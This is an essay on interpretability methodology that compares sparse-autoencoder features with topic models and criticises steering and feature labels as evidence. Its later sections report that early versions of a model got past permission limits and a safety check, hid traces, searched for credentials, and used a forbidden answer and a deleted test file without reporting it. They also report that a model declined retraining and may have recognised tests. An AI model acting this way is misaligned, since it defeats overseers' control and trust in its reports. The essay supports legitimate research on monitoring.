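Schmidt also preferred simple methods because more people can argue with them. Suppose he plotted how often books mention Istanbul and concluded that it was an obscure town until Atatürk's policies made it famous in about 1930. Anyone familiar with Turkish history could point out, without knowing any statistics, that most writers in English called the city Constantinople until about then.

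If Schmidt made the same claim with a topic model, only people who understand topic models could criticize it in an informed way. Even they would struggle, because the result depends on choices that are hard to explain to other scholars. He expected that authors would end up asking readers to trust their authority.

SAE features are even more complicated, but the passages that activate them are in ordinary language. When the model and the SAE are public, an outsider can also test a feature on new sentences. Ronge and colleagues did this and found that a feature in Llama 3.1 labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffin". With a private model, they would have had only the label and whatever passages the company chose to show.

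An outsider who can only chat with a private model is poorly placed to study it. Dobson describes probing a closed system by giving it unexpected inputs and watching how it reacts, but considers such methods so unreliable that scholars should avoid having to rely on them. They would reveal even less about a feature, since a chat window doesn't display activations.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Dobson accepts that researchers may have to protect a model that could leak data about identifiable people, and transcripts of real users raise the same concern. But a company could keep its model private and still publish passages of public text from every band of a feature's activation strength. It could also let outsiders submit sentences and see the resulting activations. This would not expose every error, since the company would still choose which features to open to testing.

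Confidential access for a few auditors is easier to arrange. They can check the calculations, but they may lack the knowledge needed to judge a particular label. An accountant who knows nothing about SAEs might see at once that half the passages behind a "fraud" feature describe ordinary year-end adjustments, but only if she could read them.

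## Whether steering confirms a label

Researchers can raise or lower a feature's activation while a language model runs, which they call steering, and see how the output changes. Historians have no equivalent way to turn up the topic "whaling" in a novel and see how the plot changes. This difference is the strongest objection to comparing features with topics. Steering seems to test whether later calculations depend on the component in the way its label implies, which is the one premise that makes no sense for a topic.

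The arithmetic is simple. If x is the list of activations at one layer and d is the feature's direction, researchers replace x with

x′ = x + αd

and the later layers continue from x′. The strength α is positive to amplify the feature and negative to suppress it.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) think the two methods are more similar than this objection implies. They derive the usual sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss from a topic model and conclude that features are themes rather than directions for steering.

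Their topic model describes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a whole document or image. In LDA's imaginary procedure, the writer of a document repeatedly picks a topic and then a word. In Girrbach and Akata's version, the writer picks a topic and then a small arrow, which points roughly in that topic's direction and has a random length. The embedding D is the sum of all the arrows plus some noise. The derivation then has four steps:

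1. Let the number of arrows grow while each one shrinks, and let all the arrows for a topic point in exactly the same direction. The embedding becomes D = Wa + noise. The columns of W are the topics' directions, and a_k is the total strength of topic k, which can't be negative.
2. Write each strength as a_k = sθ_k, where s is the total strength of all topics and θ_k is topic k's share. If s is 10 and two topics have shares of 70% and 30%, their strengths are 7 and 3.
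3. Assume that a total strength becomes exponentially less probable as it grows, at a rate β, and that every possible set of shares is equally probable.
4. Look for the most probable strengths given the embedding. If the noise has variance σ², this means minimising

(1/2σ²) ‖D − Wa‖² + β Σ_k a_k

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the squared error plus λ Σ_k a_k, with λ = 2σ²β, which is the SAE loss with its sparsity penalty. On this reading, the penalty amounts to assuming that total strengths are usually small.

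The match is real, but it depends on convenient choices. LDA can be set to expect only a few topics in each document, whereas step 3 treats all mixtures as equally likely and gets its sparsity from the total strength. An earlier abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* called the model an extension of LDA, but the version that appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 describes it as "inspired by" LDA.

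The conclusion about steering doesn't follow from the derivation, which covers only how an embedding is put together, not what the network does with it next. Suppose two networks produce identical activations at layer 10, but only one of them uses a certain direction in its later layers. An SAE trained on layer 10 would be the same for both, because its loss depends only on the activations. The form of the loss therefore can't show whether a feature is steerable.

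The result also covers embeddings of whole documents, for which themes are natural components. The activations at a single token in the middle of a model may also have to encode information that isn't a theme, such as whether a bracket is still open. In their own experiments, Girrbach and Akata study themes. They compare the coherence and variety of SAE topics with those of topics from other models, and trace thematic changes in Japanese woodblock prints.

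Steering with single features often disappoints, plausibly because each feature works in combination with others. Researchers can test this explanation by steering with combinations of features.

In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) introduce Mechanistic Topic Models, which are topic models fitted to SAE features instead of words. The team includes Blei, who helped invent LDA. They count how often each feature is strongly active in a document and treat these counts like word counts. The simplest version fits ordinary LDA to them, so each topic is a list of features with probabilities. A language model then describes each topic from the labels of its top features.

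One of Zheng and colleagues' examples is Benjamin Zephaniah's poem "The British", which presents the country's history of immigration as a recipe. Their topic model finds topics about ethnicity and cultural identity and about social justice, as well as one about food. They then combine the directions of a topic's features into a single steering vector, and report that these vectors steer a model's writing effectively without making it worse.

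Both teams assume that the numbers they study are sums of directions, but they disagree about steering. Zheng and colleagues' topics are themes by any definition, and adding a topic to the activations changes what the model writes, so a component can evidently be both a theme and steerable. However, their topic descriptions depend on feature labels, so a mislabelled feature can also mislead readers about the topic. The team filters out features that look spurious and refines the descriptions afterwards.

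### A test with two parts

Ronge and colleagues, who found the "coffee" feature that activates on "coffin", also steered Llama 3.1 with its features. They judge labels by a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- The part is active when instances of the concept occur in the input.
- Changing the part changes the role that the concept plays in the output.

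In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it stops the network from doing sums it could do before.

The definition combines the observational and causal readings of "stands for", and a label that meets both conditions is much better supported than one based on top passages. But the first condition is too weak, because it requires recall but not precision. The Llama feature that was active on almost 97% of tokens would nearly meet it for any concept. The second condition is more demanding than it looks, because a model that writes the word "sum" more often under steering may still add exactly as before.

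Ronge and colleagues got these results, among others:

| Feature label (shortened) | Layer | Strength | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 18 | 2 | The model's favourite drink went from a margarita to coffee |
| Coffee and related terms | 18 | −2 | A Swedish breakfast item from Brazil was no longer coffee but something "100% natural" |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | 17 | 10 | "The best thing that ever happened to me" led into a sad story |
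| "Would have" and similar phrases | 19 | 15 | A description of photosynthesis filled up with hypothetical statements |
| Lists and list-making | 16 | 15 | A description of photosynthesis became a list |
| Tennis | 16 | 1 | The favourite sport went from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 16 | 2 | The favourite sport was tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | The favourite drink went from a margarita to coffee |
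| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 8 | Tea came first and coffee later, and the grammar began to break down |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird went from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The successes are impressive, particularly for abstract labels like "would have". But the right steering strength varies from 2 to 15, and a label doesn't indicate which strength to use. Steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee" but have different effects.

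This leaves researchers a lot of freedom. A team that tries the tennis feature at strength 1 gets soccer and may doubt the label. If another team tries strength 2, it gets tennis and may stop there, satisfied with the label. When researchers raise the strength until the expected word appears, confirmation bias can affect steering as easily as it affects reading.

The failures are hard to interpret too. Ronge and colleagues show one short continuation for each prompt and strength, and the model's output is partly random. Any small disturbance might have changed the sport from baseball to soccer. To find out whether the tennis feature was responsible, they would have needed many continuations and a comparison with random directions of the same size.

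*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used a more systematic version of the test. The researchers edited camera images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how much each SAE feature's activation changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. Features that responded to the edits also tended to make the car brake when amplified. The study plots only features that responded strongly to an edit, but the two measurements were independent, so their agreement is good evidence that these features help to control braking.

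### When several labels predict the same effect

Steering can show that a feature affects a model's behaviour without showing what the feature represents. If amplifying a "stop sign" feature makes a self-driving car brake, that fits the label, but it fits "something ahead requires stopping" just as well, because red lights and pedestrians are also reasons to brake.

A steering experiment can succeed even when the label is bad, as Ronge and colleagues' "exposure" feature shows. The label mentions exposure to hazards or influential experiences. When they suppressed the feature at strength −10 and asked about chemical experiments, the model stopped recommending goggles and talked about pouring out chemicals properly. Had they stopped there, they could have counted the label as confirmed. But they also tried a prompt about a photographer's settings, and the steered model wrote about changing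 the "way a picture looks" instead of adjusting the "exposure" of the image. Both results fit a different label, the word "exposure" in any sense, but only the photography prompt could distinguish it from the original label.

Suppressing the "coff" feature had a similarly narrow effect. In a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so it could still refer to the right object and had lost only one way of naming it.

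Suppose that amplifying a feature labelled "deception" makes an agent report that all twelve tests of a pump passed when two of them failed. The label "good news" would also explain this report. To tell which label fits better, a team could amplify the feature in a case where all twelve tests passed but the agent earns a commission if the user buys a new pump. If the feature represents deception, the agent should now invent failures, whereas a feature for good news should lead it to report truthfully that every test passed.

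*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label written from top passages may describe when a feature is active and leave out what it does. For example, the automated label for the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 omits the name the neuron adds. The paper cites Arad and colleagues, who found that features rarely score well both on what activates them and on what they do to the output.

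A feature also doesn't need to have the same effect in every context. For example, a feature for negation would presumably favour different words in "the bridge is not safe" and "the soup is not hot". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues more generally that a feature can contribute coherently without pushing the output in one fixed direction. It proposes repeating the same intervention in many contexts and looking for a pattern in the effects. A label can therefore be right even if the effect of steering varies, and a single striking example isn't enough to confirm it.

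### When several directions have the same effect

Steering in different directions can also produce the same output. Suppose a model has two activations and its output depends only on the first. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) to them has the same effect on the output, although the two directions are 68 degrees apart. An experimenter who sees only the output can't tell which direction the network "really" uses.

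Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the output is roughly proportional to Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect (Jv₀ = 0), adding any multiple of it to v leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well.

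They tested this on two open models with vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the vector made little difference to the trait. The average effect size was 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other, and anything below 0.2 usually counts as negligible. In a second test, they used different methods to extract two vectors for sentiment. The vectors pointed 123 degrees apart, yet their effects differed by only 0.19.

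The mathematics is sound, but the experiments are weaker than they look. The random direction had length one, so if the original vector was much longer, adding the two barely changed its direction. The sentiment result could also have come out equal because neither vector had much effect. The vectors came from contrasting prompts rather than an SAE, though the algebra applies to any direction. SAEs with largely random directions scored as well on editing as fully trained ones, which also suggests that steering does not confirm a label.

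Amplifying a direction can even produce the expected effect by a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. A direction may combine one part that varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers with another that can affect later layers but normally stays constant. Activations along this direction vary with the concept, and steering along it changes the output, so it passes both parts of Freiesleben's test. Yet the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on it. Switching the feature off when it is active at its usual strength is a useful second check, because it tests whether the model's output depended on the feature in that case, whereas strong amplification tests only what the model can be made to do.

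### Assumptions that papers leave out

An economist who finds that people earn more after a training course has to explain why they wouldn't have earned more anyway. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a measured effect supports a particular causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state theirs, and that few do.

Lin and Liu list four assumptions about SAE features. The first is that the features are the units the network itself uses, not an arbitrary way of dividing its activations. The second is that they can't be broken down into simpler features. The third is that each one corresponds to a single concept, and the fourth is that together they include everything that matters for the behaviour. Lin and Liu note that steering shows that a feature is causally relevant but doesn't test the first two assumptions. The first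 is doubtful because SAEs with different seeds find different features, and the second because one SAE's "Einstein" feature broke down into several parts.

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as a large steering effect, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu then audited 30 papers, of which 19 did so under a strict rule and 26 under a lenient one. These included all six papers on SAEs. None of the 30 was recorded as having a section on assumptions.

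That last figure should carry little weight, since the coders in the second audit read only abstracts and basic details, and a section on assumptions would be in the body of a paper. The coders also agreed only moderately on which papers treated a score as causal support. The smaller audit covered the main text, but one person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers to make a point. They say that neither audit measures how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state them.

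They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. They also consider the reply that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Ronge and colleagues lean towards a similar view. They point out that regulators approve drugs on evidence of their effects in patients, without knowing every molecular pathway, and suggest that AI safety should likewise concentrate on predicting and controlling output. That is a good policy for a team that uses a feature to control a model, but it doesn't help a team that cites an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that a model is being honest.

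### Controls for one variable at a time

A random direction, the obvious control for steering, may be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a stricter control, built by the same procedure as the direction being tested but with the variable's identity removed.

In the experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

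In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted direction almost perfectly recovered which option the expert had named. Erasing it shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word by only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did, but reliably more than erasing random directions with a realistic geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the record of which option the expert had named and fitted a new direction in the same way. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so using only the random control would have made the result look like a success.

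The proposed rule compares the two effects:

R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the tested direction|

To pass, a feature must have an R whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 0.5. For a "deception" feature, a team could shuffle the labels that mark transcripts as deceptive, repeat the whole search for the best feature, and steer with the feature it finds. Suppose the real feature raises the rate of false reports from 10% to 40%, and the feature from the shuffled search raises it to 31%. R is the second increase divided by the first, or 21/30 = 0.7, so the real feature fails. Most of its effect comes from disturbing the model in ways that aren't specific to deception.

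The edits to the tested direction and to the controls must also match in size. This is easy to arrange when researchers add a fixed multiple of each direction, but erasing a direction removes only as much of it as the activations contain, and that amount differs between directions. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met Eftekharizadeh's criterion in one type of test, but the edits to the tested direction in that test were roughly three and twelve times as large as those to the two controls. Eftekharizadeh noted that this difference in size could also explain the pass.

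Scrambling isn't a perfect control, since it also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. All the effects in the experiment were also far smaller than a change from margaritas to coffee, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary steering results would fail this control. Failing wouldn't prove a label wrong, because the network might use the concept through some other direction. In Eftekharizadeh's terms, the claim would be "not established".

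### Neurons or features

Researchers can avoid Lin and Liu's first assumption, that SAE features are the network's own units, by studying neurons. The network multiplies a neuron's activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the activations that later layers take as input. Researchers can find neurons without training a second model, so what they find doesn't depend on a second model's random seed.

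Cammarata estimates that in one model from the Qwen family, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These estimates challenge the old objection that neurons are too mixed to label. On this account, many neurons seem mixed because their jobs grew from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single thing.

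In one test of neuron labels, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, had a judge model predict its strong activations from the label alone, and put the predicted values back. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. It is a better test than steering towards an expected word, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the predicted activations. But a label for something that always accompanies the true cause in the test passages would score equally well. Predictions from the labels about whether a neuron would be active in a passage were also 95% accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart.

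Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors neurons add to the activations steer a model about as well as trained methods do. This strengthens the case for neurons as tools, but it also means that successful steering can't show which kind of unit is the right one, since more than one kind works.

Choosing neurons replaces one assumption with another, that a single neuron is a large enough unit to explain a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved tend to represent related concepts. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact, and the largest needs about 286,000. If lying is also spread across many neurons, a team could label one neuron "deception", confirm the label by steering, and still learn little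 when that neuron is inactive, because the model could lie using the others.

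## Feature labels as safety evidence: the Claude Mythos Preview report

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its abilities and safety tests. Thirty-two of its pages cover what happened inside the model while it misbehaved, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" beside transcript excerpts. Some of Anthropic's general conclusions about the model rely on these labels. The analyses used various early versions, and Anthropic warns that the final model may behave differently.

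### How Anthropic found and named the features

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They took the activations from a version partway through post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant. They then used its features to search training transcripts for misconduct:

1. An automated program produced pairs of texts with and without a given concept and found features that told them apart. The concepts included deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The researchers added other features that they had noticed while reading transcripts.
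2. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each sampled transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
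5. People read the most worrying groups.

Step 4 addresses the difference between mentioning a thing and doing it, which many studies of features ignore. But it also removes cases where label and behaviour don't match, so readers can't tell from the published examples how common they are. Anthropic gives no precision or recall for any feature.

Step 3 flags many harmless transcripts. If a team watched 50 unrelated features, the chance that an ordinary transcript reached the top 1% on at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. That is acceptable for a filter that people check afterwards, but a flag would be a poor basis for calling a model manipulative.

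Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to summarise in sentences the content of the activations at a single token. Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can contain invented details, but regards a concept as solidly supported if it appears in them consistently, especially at several tokens.

This rule is reasonable for catching random errors. It is less useful for catching systematic ones, because neighbouring tokens share a context and the same tool describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to describe tense conversations as tests, it may do so at every token. A sceptic can also check a feature's label against the passages that activate the feature, but a sentence from the verbalizer describes only one set of activations and comes with no such passages.

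### Labels beside behaviour

These are the main episodes for which Anthropic cites features. The last two are the cases of concealment.

| What the model did | Features cited (some labels shortened) | What the transcript showed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the criteria that would decide its score | Strategic manipulation | The search |
| Went outside the tools it had for a browser task | Stealthy investigation; security bypass | The commands it ran |
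| Emptied files that it had no tool to delete | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Its plan to empty them |
| Looked for login credentials it had not received | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe and risky code; persisting after failure | The search |
| Planned a way round a safety check | Policy violation; evasion; secrecy | Its admission that the check was right, then the plan |
| Got round a limit on its permissions and hid the traces | Backdoors and malware; strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | It called its approach "sneaky" |
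| Used an answer it was not supposed to see, and hid this | Cheating; privileged information; theft rationalization; avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation | It reasoned that its stated uncertainty should be "tight but not implausibly tight" |

The third column is the best part of this evidence because a reader who distrusted every label could still conclude from the transcripts that early versions of the model broke rules and twice covered it up. The labels are the basis for a further claim about what the model was aware of, which is stronger in some parts of the card than in others.

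In its detailed discussion of the search for credentials, Anthropic finds no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, only that it knew they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. For the safety check, the features suggested that the model represented its plan as evasion, while the verbalizer suggested that it considered the plan legitimate. The researchers accepted both and concluded that the model registered the evasion without judging it wrong. The summary near the start of the card is less cautious. Anthropic writes there that in the concealment episodes, the features show early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive".

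In the concealment episodes, the model had also written about suspicion and sneakiness, so features for those topics would be active on its own words. The secrecy features in the safety-check case are more informative, because the text they were active on didn't mention concealment. Even there, "leaving something out" might describe them just as well as "secrecy" does. Checking whether they are also active in transcripts where the model has permission to leave the same thing out would help decide between the two labels.

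The emptied files are the one case where the concern depends mostly on the label. A bug had left the model without the deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid way to finish the task. Anthropic worried that rewarding this would teach the model to ignore a restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong. If the "guilt and shame" feature is actually active on apologies for a makeshift solution, that worry is much weaker, although rewarding workarounds might still be unwise.

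### Steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic reran the task in which the model had searched for credentials many times, raising or lowering the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Both changes reduced the searching, whereas raising a feature that simply promoted risky behaviour should have increased it. With the feature lowered, the model didn't consider looking for credentials and tried to do the task by ordinary means. Raising it often made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and decline to go on, even at steering strengths well below those that garbled the output. In some other situations, moderate steering increased misconduct and stronger steering led to refusals.

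Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so that a slight increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers a refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated emotions, the closest being "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

The similarity is small. The top three emotion directions each have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature's direction. That is probably far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but its square is 0.017, so each of the ten emotion directions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's direction. The ten also aren't separate pieces of evidence, since the directions for "hateful" and "enraged" presumably resemble each other.

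A simpler explanation is that the feature represents security warnings, like those a colleague writes when reviewing code. A strong internal signal for "warning" might well lead the model to refuse without any emotion. A team could test the two labels by raising the feature while the model writes a harmless program. The code should become riskier if the feature represents unsafe code, while the comments should contain more cautions if it represents security warnings. Anthropic shows no control direction for this experiment, but a general disturbance would hardly explain why searching decreased in two distinct ways.

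This result matters for monitoring because a high activation of the feature could mean that the model is about to do something risky or that it is about to refuse. Nobody can tell which from the label alone, so someone has to read what the model did next.

Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. This is a problem for anyone who tracks a feature across versions of a model, much as Schmidt's changing topics were a problem for historians who charted them over a century. If raising a feature's activation promotes misconduct in one version and triggers refusals in the next, a doubling of its average activation between the two could accompany safer behaviour.

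The researchers found no clear relationship between the effect of steering a feature and how much its activation had shifted during training. They sometimes learned more by searching the training data for phrases from the misconduct. In those cases, training had rewarded closely related behaviour, which explained the change without feature labels.

### Peiris's rival reading of the emotion directions

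Besides SAE features, Anthropic used directions for emotions and personality traits. The researchers derived the emotion directions from stories, as in the earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue under steering. Strengthening the directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening those for frustration, paranoia, or the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity along the positive emotion directions. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions lead the model to act at once and negative ones lead it to stop and think.

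Peiris proposes that the model represents situations and that the emotion directions capture only part of that representation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from stories about desperate characters will also respond to having few options left. Steering with that direction works to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together. On this view, paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect because both belong to situations that call for care, although one is an emotion and the other a personality trait.

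Another of Peiris's examples comes from the card's section on model welfare. Activation of the "desperate" direction rose while the model was failing to prove something, then fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain if the directions track emotions. This example is weak, because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. An emotion depends on what someone believes has happened, and a functional counterpart of an emotion might too.

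The test Peiris proposes is more valuable than the example. Anthropic analysed the concealment episodes with SAE features and the verbalizer, but published no readings from the emotion directions. In one episode, the verbalizer's output referred to excitement while the model worked out how to get round the limit, but was purely strategic during the cleanup. Peiris proposes running the emotion directions on the whole episode. If they track what drives the model, they should be active in both phases. If they only track situations that people describe emotionally, they should become inactive during the cleanup while the concealment features stay active.

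Inactive emotion directions would be a clear warning to anyone who relied on them for monitoring. They would be weaker evidence for Peiris's theory, because the directions might work badly on computer code. Active directions wouldn't be conclusive evidence of emotions either, since a cover-up is also a situation that people describe as frightening or exciting.

Peiris suggests two further checks. One is to calculate how similar the concealment features are to the emotion directions, which needs no new transcripts. The other is to see whether features for reward hacking become active before or after "desperate" rises. If they become active first or at the same time, Peiris argues, desperation accompanies the hack rather than causing it.

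### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic tried to measure how often the model recognises a test without saying so. The evidence comes mainly from the verbalizer. The researchers first removed simulated audits in which the model was told about testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in the remaining audits, and a language model judged whether the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a test.

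The model showed some awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of turns, usually without mentioning it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In a comparison set of 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed such awareness.

The card's summary, however, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considers that it may be in a test. This figure seems to come from counting conversations instead of turns, since 71.3% of conversations had no unspoken awareness. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.924⁴) of containing at least one such turn. Both figures can be right, but only the 7.6% is comparable with the 0.3% for internal use.

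The comparison with internal use shows that the verbalizer doesn't describe everything as a test, but it can't establish that the model believed it was being tested during the audits, because the two sets of transcripts also differ in subject. The audits include threats to shut the model down and an attempt to buy weapons-grade uranium, while the staff mostly wanted code. Text about AI models in dramatic situations is often about tests, so the verbalizer might mention tests because of the subject alone. Anthropic acknowledges that apparent awareness of being tested could also be more common in higher-stakes real use.

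As a second method, the researchers derived a direction from prompts that differed in whether they presented a situation as a test. They found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so it gave those results only limited support. The card's four examples are all cases that both methods flagged. This makes the individual cases more convincing, but readers can't use them to judge how reliable the 7.6% figure is.

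The steering experiment on evaluation awareness has better controls. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring, and compared the effects with those of directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. The controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This is decent evidence that something in these directions makes the model more careful, though it might be a general wariness of being watched.

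### An inactive feature as evidence of an accident

In the second concealment episode, the model was debugging an unrelated problem when it ran an overly broad search that returned the forbidden answer. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search. Anthropic took this to suggest that the search was "genuinely accidental".

An inactive feature is usually weaker evidence than an active one. Suppose that, before looking at the features, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the search was deliberate. Suppose also that at least one concerning feature is active in 60% of deliberate searches (the recall) and in 5% of accidental ones (the false alarm rate). These figures are invented. If a feature is active, the odds change by

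recall / false alarm rate = 0.60 / 0.05 = 12

and the probability of a deliberate search rises to 12/13, or 92%. If every feature is inactive, they change by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate) = 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42

and the probability falls only to 30%. With the same false alarm rate, an inactive feature would be as informative as an active one only if recall were 95%. A low false alarm rate makes an active feature strong evidence, but it does almost nothing for an inactive one.

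When Anthropic reports that a feature was active, critics can read the feature's passages and dispute its label. A report that no concerning feature was active is also harder to check, because it covers every feature that might have mattered, including any that the SAE lacks.

In another episode in the same card, the model deleted a test file to get round a problem and didn't mention it in its final report. At about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer described the model as thinking about how a grader would score its work, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If an SAE can miss something this important in one episode, the absence of active features in another should be treated as weak evidence. SAEs also missed features in tests on artificial data, where they recovered mostly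 the common ones.

The feature evidence is partly defensible, because features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared. The SAE therefore contained relevant features, and they worked in this transcript. But a feature for having privileged information might be active only once the model has it, not while the model is trying to get it. The best evidence for an accident is probably the transcript itself, which shows the model working on a different problem.

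The features that were active later are also hard to interpret. When the model reasoned that its actions were unintentional, "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" were active, and Anthropic inferred that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. If the search was an accident, though, that part of the explanation was true. Perhaps the model saw the answer by accident and then made excuses for using it. But a feature that is active on all excuses, true or false, would also have been active here.

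Anthropic could measure the recall it needs by, for example, instructing the model to look for the answer in 50 versions of the task. If concerning features were active in 45 of them, recall would be 90%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 79%. With the same 5% false alarm rate, finding the features inactive would lower a 50% probability of snooping to about 10%, or to 18% if recall were at that lower limit. Snooping on instruction may look different inside the model from unprompted snooping, so recall for unprompted snooping could be lower.

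### System cards after April 2026

In February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE features and an early form of the verbalizer as methods the company had "experimented with". By June, Anthropic was using such methods routinely. For Claude Mythos 5, it ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator then examined the worst cases, mostly with a newer kind of verbalizer. Its instructions were to look for signs that the model's activations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning. This is an efficient way to find hidden motives, but it invites confirmation bias, as any search for one thing does.

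The cautions became stronger as well. In April, if the verbalizer consistently mentioned a concept, that counted as solid evidence that the model represented it. In June, Anthropic wrote that the verbalizer's descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept. In one audit, an investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything, but the verbalizer described it as "weighing sabotage". The researchers warned that the verbalizer might be reflecting the subject of the conversation.

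An emotion probe labelled "feeling bored" also flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution and left this out of its report. Nobody would have expected this from the label, but the probe was useful there whether or not the model's behaviour was related to boredom.

Anthropic tried again to use SAEs to study the model's awareness of graders, and failed. The researchers thought either the SAEs lacked the features or the procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. They relied on the verbalizer and probes instead, then used steering to test the effect of grader awareness. Suppressing it made the model less likely to advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. These habits also declined when the researchers made the training tasks look more like real use, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so they concluded that other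 things influence the habits too. This is a good example of testing a causal claim in more than one way and reporting that the evidence only partly supported it.

The results on evaluation awareness were less clear than in April. Anthropic compared the verbalizer, probes, and the model's own answer when asked whether a transcript was a test. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Anthropic also suppressed three directions. Only one clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misconduct, and some control directions changed misconduct by a comparable amount. The increase in misconduct may therefore have little to do with evaluation awareness.

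Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is again firmer in its summary than in its details. The summary states that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. That sentence omits the warning about what the verbalizer can establish.

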